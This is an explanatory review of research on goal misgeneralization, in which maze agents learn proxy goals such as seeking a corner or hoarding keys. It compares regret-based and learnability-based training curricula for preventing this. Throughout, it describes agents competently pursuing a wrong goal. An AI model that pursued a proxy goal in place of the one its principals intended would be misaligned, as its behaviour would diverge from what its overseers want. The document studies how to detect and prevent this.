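At the lowest α, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels in a full run of Cheese in the Corner. Its edits never moved the cheese, so the mice could have seen it in at most about 16 positions outside the corner, on a grid with roughly 125 free squares. They must therefore have generalised from a few positions to many others.

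To test whether domain randomization only needed more time, the researchers extended its training in Cheese on a Dish to 1.5 billion steps. At α = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower values of α, the extra training helped progressively less, and domain randomization did not match the results most of the regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps. With only three runs per setting, the exact thresholds are uncertain, but a twofold difference in computing time cannot explain a gap that remained after more than seven times as much training.

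### Checking that the failures were competent

A low return on the test levels could also mean that the mouse had got lost, so the researchers checked this with two other measurements.

The first was return on ordinary levels. It was high in the cheese tasks for every method at every α, so the mice could navigate. It was also high in Keys and Chests, except for agents trained at α = 1, which had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

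The second was a score for the proxy goal on the distinguishing test levels, which the researchers never used in training. The mouse earned 1 for its first visit to the corner in one task and 1 for reaching the dish in another. Keys and Chests had no score this simple, so the researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. Those levels have only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many. The proxy score rose as the true return fell.

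Together, these measurements are good evidence that most of the lost return came from pursuing the wrong goal. They are averages over many levels, so they cannot show what went wrong in any particular maze. The proxy score can also reveal behaviour that barely affects the return. For example, with a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that made a 20-step detour through the corner would lose only 2% of its reward.

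### How rare levels came to fill the buffer

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, but in one training level out of 1,000, called a distinguishing level, the cheese is elsewhere. With 256 new levels in each batch, a distinguishing level appears about once every four batches. The mouse scores 0 there but could have scored nearly 1, so its regret is nearly 1, compared with nearly 0 on ordinary levels. The distinguishing level goes to the top of the buffer, and the mouse practises on it repeatedly. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese there, its regret falls and other levels take priority. All the regret-based methods also quickly removed mazes with the cheese sealed off.

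Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether this happened by recording what share of the levels chosen by the adversary were distinguishing. For positive values of α, the adversary generally chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. The adversary had no labels for the two kinds of level and selected them by regret alone.

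Replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced. At α = 0.00001, the generator produces a distinguishing level about once in 390 batches, and at α = 0 it never produces one. Robust PLR can train the mouse repeatedly on the few it finds, but always with the same walls and starting square. ACCEL can turn one such level into many similar ones, which probably explains much of its advantage.

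The researchers tested this by changing what ACCEL's edits could do. The table describes the four versions for Cheese in the Corner.

| Edits | Effect on the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | Never moves | Best of the three restricted versions |
| Reset every time | Moves to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Worst of the three |
| Reset some of the time | Each of the 12 edits has a 1-in-12 chance of being such a reset | In between |
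| Unrestricted | Always moves to a random square | Prevented the wrong goal even at α = 0 |

If the cheese's position is reset every time a level is edited and α is 0.01, 99 out of 100 edited copies of a distinguishing level have the cheese back in the corner, so ACCEL can hardly build on the distinguishing levels it finds. If resets happen only some of the time, about 35% of edited levels are not reset and keep the cheese where it was.

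The unrestricted version succeeded at α = 0 because its edits supplied the exceptions that the generator lacked. It filled the buffer with distinguishing levels under both estimates of regret. The original ACCEL, described by Parker-Holder and colleagues, could also move the goal, so this version is not especially contrived. But the researchers chose an edit that moves the cheese, and a developer who knew to do that could also have put the exceptions into the training distribution. The method would be more useful to a developer who doesn't know which change matters and so lets the edits change everything they can.

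### Why estimated regret failed with keys and chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate can detect a flaw in the agent's behavior only if the agent has at some point done better on that level. In the cheese tasks, a mouse heading for the corner or the dish may come across the cheese by chance. In Keys and Chests, where the maze has three chests and seven more keys than the mouse needs, the mouse is much less likely to open every chest by chance.

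Suppose the best possible return is 2.9 on each of two levels. On the distinguishing level, the mouse opens one chest every time and spends the rest of the episode collecting keys. On the ordinary level, it usually does well, with some variation.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
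| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An adversary using true regret would choose the first level, but one using the estimate would choose the second, giving the mouse even less practice at levels with too many keys than under domain randomization. The estimate also skewed robust PLR's choice of levels, but ACCEL performed worse. The researchers suggested that ACCEL's greater flexibility had become a disadvantage. ACCEL makes more copies of high-scoring levels, so a biased score can fill the buffer with the wrong kind of level.

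ACCEL also held up in this task when it used exact regret, which shows that the estimate caused the failure. The best result in the study therefore depended on knowing the answer to every level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) continued work on this problem with an estimate meant to better identify challenging levels.

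### Blind spots in the maze

An average over 256 levels can hide a consistent failure in a few of them. To look for such failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each training setting in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the walls and starting square the same and moved the cheese through 122 positions.

Mice trained with more advanced methods or higher values of α generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions. But the maps also showed blind spots, positions where a mouse did badly despite doing well elsewhere. A mouse that failed at 6 of the 122 positions would lose only about 5% of its average return, but its worst-case regret would be close to 1. By the standard of the regret theorem, it would be almost as bad as a mouse that always went to the corner. Each map comes from one training run and one maze, so they cannot show how common blind spots are.

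Another experiment restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square region around the top-left corner, although the test mazes could have it anywhere. Domain randomization did poorly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods again chose more of the distinguishing levels, and in some cases this was enough to train mice to find the cheese outside the region. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because the adversary could not produce many of the test mazes. The result is encouraging for developers who can create some distinguishing levels but not all of them.

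### A dish that was easy to notice

The mouse observed the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the squares that contained one kind of object. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The researchers added the extra dish grids to encourage the mouse to learn the proxy.

When only one grid marked the dish, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding copies of that grid made domain randomization much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary also chose distinguishing levels about as often as before. This makes sense because regret depends on what the mouse does and the reward it earns, not on how many grids mark the dish.

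The result for domain randomization in this task therefore depends partly on a deliberate bias, though the bias is a reasonable model of tasks in which a proxy is easier to detect than the intended goal. Even without a deliberate bias, some of the shapes and colours that Brown and Young used influenced what their agents pursued more than others did. A cross shape had the most influence and the colour black the least. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and did not test curricula.

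### How far the mazes can stand in for harder tasks

In these experiments, the researchers needed to know the proxy goal to build the two kinds of level, set α and score the mice. A developer who didn't know it could still use regret to train an agent, but would not know how rare the distinguishing levels were or which wrong goal to test for.

The mazes were also small and fully visible, and each task had one obvious proxy goal. A program could generate and solve the mazes quickly, and random changes to the cheese, dish, keys and chests easily produced levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In a harder task, the proxy may depend on a combination of features that random changes would almost never produce.

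Nothing harmful could happen in the maze experiments. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparing an agent with the best possible result cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A mouse that always waits in the empty corner gets a return of 0, the same as a maze without a mouse, so by that measure even this mouse does no harm. The experiments are therefore evidence about how agents acquire wrong goals, but not about how much damage such agents would do.

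### Extensions in 2026

Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments. A public code library, *jaxgmg*, provides versions of all three tasks and others, such as Lava Land and Monster World. Its documentation describes it as unfinished research code, and its built-in training program supports only Cheese in the Corner so far.

The closest extension came from a team that included Farrugia-Roberts, one of the two researchers who co-led the 2025 work. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, removed the inner walls from Cheese in the Corner and trained a similar network. The cheese was on a random square in 40% to 70% of the training levels, far more than in most of the 2025 runs. The room was simple enough for the researchers to compute the mouse's exact regret and examine its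 behaviour for every combination of mouse and cheese positions.

In a typical run with the cheese placed randomly in 60% of training levels, the mouse went through three stages. It began by moving up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it took a shortest route to the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Some runs with a higher percentage of random placements skipped the middle stage. A developer who stopped training during the middle stage would have had a mouse that went to the corner, even though most training levels had the cheese on a random square.

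Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby settings of the network have almost the same regret. Its average estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. In their theory of an idealized learner, a simpler policy with higher regret can win until the number of episodes n reaches the point where

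n / log n = Δλ / ΔG

Here Δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies, and ΔG is the difference in their average regret. A mouse in the middle stage loses return only when the cheese is away from the corner, so ΔG is proportional to α. Cutting α by a factor of 100 would make n / log n 100 times larger, so the mouse would keep seeking the corner for much longer.

The formula also suggests why regret-based selection might help. An adversary that chose distinguishing levels more often would increase ΔG and could make the switch to the cheese happen earlier. Elliott and colleagues did not test this, since they kept the mixture of levels fixed during each run. They also have not proved that ordinary training follows the idealized learner, although the stages in their experiments occurred in the order it predicts.

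## Choosing training levels by regret or by learnability, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, a year before the maze experiments, environment-design researchers published two criticisms of using regret to choose training levels. Beukman and colleagues showed that training can get stuck on levels where the agent's regret is high but cannot fall. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* that the usual estimates of regret tend to favour levels the agent has already mastered. They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, a score that is highest where the agent succeeds about half the time. Both groups wanted more capable agents. For a mouse that can navigate but ignores the cheese, choosing by regret and choosing by learnability can lead to quite different levels.

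### Regret that cannot fall

A T-maze is a corridor that splits into a left arm and a right arm. In the example from Beukman and colleagues, the goal is at the end of the left arm in one version and the right arm in the other, and the agent cannot see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1. An agent that picks an arm at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both versions. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one version and 2 in the other. No policy can get the larger of the two regrets below 1.

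The same training program can also produce ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret in them is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret settles on choosing each of the two T-mazes half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes. An agent that fails every ordinary maze has the same worst-case regret, 1.0, as one that solves them all. The researchers named this problem regret stagnation.

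Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, breaks such ties by considering the remaining levels. It works in rounds:

1. The agent and the adversary train until neither can do better by changing alone. In the example, the agent learns to guess in T-mazes.
2. The program fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose.
3. The adversary starts again without those levels. The ordinary mazes now have the highest regret, so the agent practises on them.
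4. The rounds continue until the adversary has chosen every level at least once.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones. The agent can improve only where it can tell it is not in an earlier level. If an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze throughout, for example, the agent would have to behave the same way in both.

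They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, against robust PLR, using exact regret so that errors in estimating regret could not explain the results. When the generator could produce both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, robust PLR trained its agents almost entirely on T-mazes, and those agents did worse than ReMiDi's on unseen ordinary mazes.

In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary could hide the answer, and doing so multiplied the rewards by 10. With the answer hidden, the agent can only guess, so its average return is 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, and its regret is about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret cannot exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and its agents failed even when they could see it. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct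 lever when they could see the answer.

Stagnation did less damage in a test where the adversary could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR again trained its agents almost entirely on levels from which they could learn nothing more, but they still solved many of the test mazes.

The researchers had designed all these tasks to contain regret that cannot fall. They said stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing estimates of regret are inaccurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues called for better estimates because exact regret had worked well in their fully visible mazes. But better estimates could make stagnation worse where an agent sees only part of a level.

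### How hidden information weakens the guarantee

The 2025 guarantee for fully visible levels starts from the fact that a single policy can have no regret anywhere. No such policy exists at the fork of a T-maze. For agents that cannot see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues defined the irreducible regret of a distribution as the smallest average regret that any available policy can achieve on it. They then defined a gap, g:

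g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret) − (irreducible regret in deployment)

If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, its average return in deployment is within ε + g of the best possible. If the agent can see everything, both terms are 0, so the policy achieves the best average return.

Two levels are enough to show the effect. In each, one arm of a fork contains cheese worth 1 and the other contains nothing. A mouse that cannot see the cheese turns left with probability q. Its regret is 1 − q when the cheese is on the left and q when it is on the right. In deployment, the cheese is on the left 90% of the time.

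| Mouse | Regret, cheese on left | Regret, cheese on right | Worst-case regret | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Turns left half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always turns right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Minimax regret selects the mouse that turns left half the time, which has an average regret of 0.5 in this deployment. The best mouse for this deployment always turns left and has an average regret of 0.1. The minimax regret mouse's average return is therefore 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 lower than the best mouse's.

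That mouse has the right goal and lacks only information, but the gap can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose the ordinary mazes in Beukman and colleagues' example contain cheese worth 0.9, always away from the corner. A mouse that guesses in T-mazes and runs to the empty corner in every ordinary maze has a regret of 1.0 in the T-mazes and 0.9 in the ordinary ones, so it still minimizes worst-case regret. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, and one policy could solve them all, g is 1.0. The guarantee then allows a loss of 1.0, which is more than the 0.9 the cheese is worth.

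The refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which the 2025 paper recommends for large gaps, would correct this mouse's habit of running to the corner, because once the adversary has set the T-mazes aside, the largest remaining regret is in the mazes where the mouse does this. The refinement would not help the mouse at the fork, because the first round has already determined how it guesses. To average 0.9, that mouse would need training that reflects how often the cheese is on the left. Beukman and colleagues describe an earlier method, SAMPLR, that uses the true frequencies of facts the agent cannot observe. The developer has to know those frequencies, just as the model in Kirk and Krueger's ice cream example needed figures for how often it was sunny in each town.

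### Estimates that favoured mastered levels

Stagnation can occur even when a program has exact regret values. Rutherford and colleagues investigated how accurately programs estimate regret. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot steers to a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They ran the best agent trained with one version of PLR on randomly generated levels and collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of the agent's success rate.

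They compared the success rates with two common estimates of regret. MaxMC, the estimate used in robust PLR, is based on the agent's best return so far. Positive value loss is high when an episode goes better than the agent predicted. If success is worth 1 and p is the success rate, true regret on a solvable level is about 1 − p, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly with success. Positive value loss varied so much that it gave many mastered levels the same priority as half-mastered ones. The researchers suspected that the agent, which could observe little of its surroundings, was bad at predicting its own return.

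The effect on training was large. A separate comparison covered the levels that each method had kept for replay, with results averaged over training.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Kept by PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Kept by ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| Kept by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
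| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Chosen for high learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL were supposed to find levels with high regret, but they mostly kept levels that their agents could already solve. Average regret on the kept levels was at most about 0.16, on a scale where success is worth 1.

Rutherford and colleagues define a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent succeeds and can learn from that success, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, has the agent attempt 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on an equal mixture of these levels and new random ones before the selection is repeated.

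To test the trained agents, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable levels and gave each agent ten attempts at each level. They then retested each agent on the levels where it had done worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods did about equally well over the full set, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels than those trained with PLR, ACCEL or domain randomization. They also did better on their worst levels in a standard set of mazes, where most methods scored similarly on the usual hand-designed tests.

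In JaxNav, the only alternative that matched learnability was choosing levels by 1 − p after removing all the unsolvable ones, which is close to using exact regret. This suggests that the problem was in the estimates of regret rather than in regret itself, as in the later experiment with keys and chests. When the researchers left the unsolvable levels in, the same score did badly because it ranks an impossible level as highly as a solvable one that the agent always fails. Learnability avoids this by giving 0 to every level the agent never solves, whether or not the level is solvable.

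### When the mouse always ignores the cheese

One possible reason is that the agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner rather than to the cheese, and getting the cheese earns a reward of 1 however long it takes. Regret and learnability then rank five mazes very differently.

| Maze | Success rate p | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy walls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
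| Cheese in the corner, difficult walls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheese elsewhere, reached by accident one time in 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Cheese elsewhere, always ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maze where the mouse always ignores the cheese ranks highest by regret but lowest by learnability, tied with a maze the mouse has mastered and one that can't be solved. A researcher who attributes the failure to a lack of skill would skip this maze for now because it looks too hard, but one looking for wrong goals would choose it first, because no other maze gives the mouse more reason to change its goal.

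Learnability would eventually prioritize some mazes with displaced cheese. Early in training, the mazes that the mouse solves about half the time rank highest, and a maze scoring 0.0475 ranks too low to be chosen. Once the mouse can navigate well, mazes with cheese in the corner score close to 0, and those where it occasionally gets displaced cheese rank highest. The mouse sometimes bumps into cheese that lies just off its route to the corner, and practice on those mazes could gradually teach it to go further out of its way. A maze where p is exactly 0 would still get no priority.

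The program also has to measure p. By default, Sampling for Learnability runs the agent for 2,000 steps on each level, which allows 15 full attempts if each lasts 128 steps. A mouse that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of failing all 15, and the maze would then score 0.

Regret estimates based on the best return so far also start at 0 in such a maze. But after one lucky success they jump to about 0.95, while learnability is only 0.0475.

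These rankings follow from the definitions, and only an experiment can show how much they matter in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralization. They thought choosing levels by learnability might also help, to the extent that it made agents practise on distinguishing levels.

A direct test would train mice with Sampling for Learnability in Cheese in the Corner, using the same shares of distinguishing levels as the 2025 experiments. It would record how often the program chose those levels and how often the mouse succeeded on them. It could also include a variant that Rutherford and colleagues tried, which approximates true regret but gives 0 to levels the agent never solves. If the variant prevented the wrong goal and ordinary learnability did not, the likely cause would be learnability's low scores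 for levels the mouse rarely solves. If both failed while exact regret worked, the likely cause would be the score of 0 for levels the mouse never solves.

Learnability can also stagnate. An agent that keeps guessing at the fork of a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze keeps the maximum score of 0.25. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* acknowledges that its score has a similar weakness on levels with random outcomes, and suggests also measuring how fast the success rate is changing. That would lower the T-maze's score but not help with levels where the agent ignores the cheese, because a success rate that stays at 0 shows no progress either. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) suspect that some regret-like floor could appear under any score.

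### The aims of newer methods

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 show how little the goal-based view had changed environment design by then. Their stated aims were to make agents robust, to have them follow varied instructions or to teach them long sequences of skills. Preventing wrong goals was not among these aims, although some of the design choices bear on it.

Mead and colleagues wanted agents to perform better in unseen environments, which they measured by success on hand-designed mazes. They were interested in mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes of this kind, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. They trained a neural network to build each maze piece by piece as the agent explored it. The network got feedback on each piece instead of one score for the whole maze, so it could more easily learn which pieces made the maze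 difficult.

They also introduced a new estimate of regret, which is high when an agent comes to expect a good return and then falls short of it. The piece-by-piece generator with this estimate did best on test mazes that required the key, by a wider margin when the training mazes were larger, but it took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. Sampling for Learnability did poorly on the same tests. These results are indirect evidence about displaced cheese. In both cases a small share of levels calls for different behaviour, but an agent that has never used a key lacks a skill rather than the right goal.

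The new estimate could be well suited to finding a wrong goal. Suppose the mouse's value function predicts reward in the corner, much as the critic in CoinRun valued the wall. When the mouse reached an empty corner, its predicted return would drop sharply and the maze would get a high score. But the estimate can also overrate unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set it to 0 on any level the agent has never solved. That rule would exclude the mazes where the mouse always ignores the cheese.

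Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for robustness and generalisation in mazes and a walking task. They arranged levels in a graph that leads from easier levels to harder ones, for example by adding obstacles. Their program first follows random paths through the graph, moving to a harder level once the agent's average return is high enough and abandoning a path after a set number of unsuccessful rounds. It then concentrates on regions where positive value loss is high. If one step on a random path moved the cheese away from the corner, the program might abandon that path before the mouse had learned to look for the cheese.

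Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, with Dennis as an adviser, generated tasks together with levels. A task might be to go to a ball and then to a red square, and the agent receives it as a diagram of the stages to complete. When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while PLR and ACCEL found solvable combinations and did far better. When the researchers limited tasks to objects present in the level, 83.4% of the combinations were solvable, and domain randomization did as well as the other methods.

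They reported success rates on the agents' worst sampled problems and on 150 hand-designed ones. An experimenter could also use their system for a simple test of goals by keeping the level the same, changing the task from reaching the ball to reaching the square, and seeing whether the agent changed direction. An agent that went to the ball both times would be following a habit instead of the task.

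*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* came closest to the distinction between a lack of skill and a wrong goal. It used a language model to write levels for Craftax, a survival game in which players must make increasingly better equipment to win later fights. The program gave the model earlier levels with high learnability to modify, along with the agent's success rate. In 1,024 unseen worlds, the trained agents averaged a return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior, one of the later enemies, in 15% of attempts, while agents trained with the other methods never did.

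Each generated level had its own goal, but the agents could also earn Craftax's ordinary rewards, for example by collecting resources. Without an extra reward for the level's goal, they collected the easy rewards and ignored the goal. The language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goals the agents were ignoring, so the learnability scores became unreliable. The researchers called this "a fundamental alignment problem" and solved it by adding a bonus for the level's goal of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

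The bonus worked because the Craftax agents were responding to rewards available for other things. The mouse, by contrast, already earns nothing for going to the corner. A mouse that never reaches the cheese would never receive a larger reward for it, so increasing that reward would not change its behaviour.

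## What each vocabulary reveals and hides

The program that wrote Craftax levels measured only success, so a failure could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring the level's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in the 2025 maze experiments and added two more scores. The three scores together can serve as a diagnostic test.

### Three scores for one mouse

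The table applies the test to Cheese in the Corner. Ordinary levels have the cheese in the corner, and new levels have it elsewhere.

| What the mouse does | Return on ordinary levels | Return for cheese on new levels | Return for the corner on new levels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | High | High | Low | Intended goal |
| Visits the corner, then gets the cheese | High | High | High | Intended goal with a leftover habit |
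| Goes to the corner and stays | High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralization |
| Gets stuck when the cheese moves | High | Low | Low | Capability failure, or a goal nobody has scored |
| Gets stuck everywhere | Low | Low | Low | General lack of skill |

A single robustness score usually reports only the return for cheese on new levels. The corner-seeking mouse therefore scores as low as the two mice that get stuck, and the mouse that visits the corner on its way to the cheese scores as high as the one that goes straight there.

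What counts as "high" depends on the best possible score. Walls seal off the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels but only about 7% of new ones, because a corner is easier to block than an interior square. Ignoring discounting, a perfect mouse would therefore average 0.82 on ordinary levels and 0.93 on new ones. A mouse that averaged 0.82 on both would fail about 12% of the solvable new mazes, even though its equal scores might suggest that it had generalised perfectly.

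### What researchers can measure without guessing a goal

Capability language is good for catching errors like this. A program can check whether a maze is solvable from the walls, the starting square and the position of the cheese, without any theory of what the mouse is pursuing. Researchers don't need such a theory to measure difficulty, using the length of the shortest route, or coverage, which is how much of the range of possible levels the training included.

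These measurements are often enough. If a mouse gets the cheese in every solvable maze it will ever meet, nobody needs to know whether it is seeking cheese. If it fails in some of them, a developer can train it on those mazes without knowing why it fails. Regret-based curricula work this way, and the 2025 guarantee does not depend on the proxy goal either.

Describing the mouse's goal is useful when developers cannot test every maze. If they know that the mouse goes to the corner, they can predict its route through a new maze, which they could not do from its 10% success rate alone. The description also helps predict what will happen if the mouse becomes more skilful.

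### Better maps and worse results

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts what each action will do, and a reward model predicts how much reward each situation will bring. The agent imagines several sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is consistently wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

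Suppose a mouse plans this way in new mazes that have cheese worth 1 in one place and a trap worth −1 in the corner. The mouse reaches its chosen destination in 40% of mazes with a poor transition model and in 95% with a better one. The table leaves out anything the mouse meets by accident.

| What the reward model values | Average return, poor transition model | Average return, better transition model |
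|---|---|---|
| The cheese | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| The corner | −0.40 | −0.95 |

The same change to the transition model in both rows helps one mouse and harms the other. Ngo and colleagues concluded that methods that normally improve generalisation may be useless or harmful when an agent has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cited this argument to explain why their work mattered.

The argument only works in environments where the agent can be penalized. Without the trap, a corner-seeking mouse could not score below 0 however well it navigated. In CoinRun, greater skill may have helped slightly, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. The agent that followed a bad guide through coloured spheres is better support, because its skill led it to negative rewards when standing still would usually have scored higher.

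The argument also assumes that a developer can improve one part of the agent without changing the other. This separation is less clear for the agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. The paper calls the distinction between capability and goal failures sensible as a description of behaviour, but argues that better estimates would reduce both. Judging whether a target is within reach is a skill, and an agent that judges well is less likely to pursue a target that makes no sense.

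This would help an agent that was pursuing an unreachable target, but it would help the mouse less, because an empty corner is usually reachable.

Goal language also draws attention to harm that nobody, including the agent, intended. Marklund and colleagues compare this with people who cut down a rainforest and hurt the animals in pursuit of something else, without setting out to do so. A scale from the best possible outcome to the worst does not suit such cases, since the worst outcome is what a malicious agent would aim for.

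Their own scale runs from the value of the world without the agent down to what they call orthogonal value, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose a house is worth 100 to its owners without a robot, and would be worth 0 if everything in it were arranged at random. A robot that breaks a vase and leaves the house worth 99 has gone 1% of the way down this scale. One that takes the house apart for materials and leaves it worth 10 has gone 90% of the way.

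Neither vocabulary by itself provides a scale for how bad a failure is. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues counted behavior as goal misgeneralization only if it earned a low reward, but didn't define "low". A mouse waiting in a corner and a machine doing great damage can both meet that condition.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

A researcher who attributes a goal to an agent must choose among many descriptions that fit. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, with a mouse looking for cheese as their main example.

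MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure, since criticised, that treats behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that pursuing the goal would predict it. A mouse that moves at random gets the lowest score, while one that always has a single best move and makes it gets the highest.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one seeking cheese. A stone in place of the mouse cannot move, so its behaviour is also as good as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that researchers could easily fix such technical problems. In the maze experiments, for example, a program can identify the levels where walls seal off the cheese.

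Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that reaches the cheese may be seeking that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can make each description more specific by adding another condition, and the behaviour seen so far may fit every version.

An experimenter can separate some of these descriptions by building a level where they predict different actions. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by making the wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right. If two goals lead to the same actions on every level that matters, the difference between them has no practical effect on those levels. But nobody can test every possible pair of goals, and the difference may begin to matter when the agent moves to a new environment.

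Other agents make the problem worse. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just bad at following a scent, much as a researcher has to distinguish a hidden aim from a lack of skill. The calculation also has to include what each mouse expects the other to do, and it quickly becomes too large to carry out.

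Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits the agent. This is a strong objection to the claim that a network contains one true goal, but a weaker one to how Shah and colleagues use the word "goal". They already treat a goal as a description that fits what an agent does, and such a description can be useful for prediction even if others are possible.

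Researchers who look inside a network still have to decide which examples count as goal-directed, and how to tell one goal from a more detailed version of it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera that trains a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. The classifier learns from networks trained on sparse and dense feedback, on the assumption that sparse feedback produces more goal-directed networks.

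### Separating willingness from ability

Another measure, by Everitt and colleagues, addresses the difference between capability and goals more directly. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers estimate an agent's abilities in controlled tests. They then work out the best an agent with those abilities could do on the full task and compare it with what the agent actually does.

For a mouse, the controlled tests might place a reward at many different squares, one at a time, after enough training for the mouse to know to go there. Suppose these tests show that it could reach the cheese in 80% of new mazes, but it does so in only 20%. Lack of skill explains the failures in the 20% of mazes that are beyond it, but the failures in the 60% where it could have reached the cheese need a different explanation.

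*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to language models and found that goal-directedness was measurably different from performance and carried over from one task to another. This is evidence that the distinction can be useful outside mazes. However, the measure needs a named task to compare with, so it does not show which goal an agent was following when it left its abilities unused.

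The diagnostic table has the same limitation. Suppose that during training a drain was always beside the cheese in the corner, and the mouse learned to go to the drain. In the new levels, the researchers move the cheese and the drain out of the corner to separate places. The mouse goes to the drain and scores 0 for both the cheese and the corner, so it looks lost until someone thinks to count visits to the drain.

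### Shortcuts in policies and shortcuts in goals

Many examples of goal misgeneralization resemble shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that works in training but fails elsewhere, such as the background in Waterbirds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the two are similar, but that goal misgeneralization concerns shortcuts in the reward function an agent appears to follow rather than in its policy.

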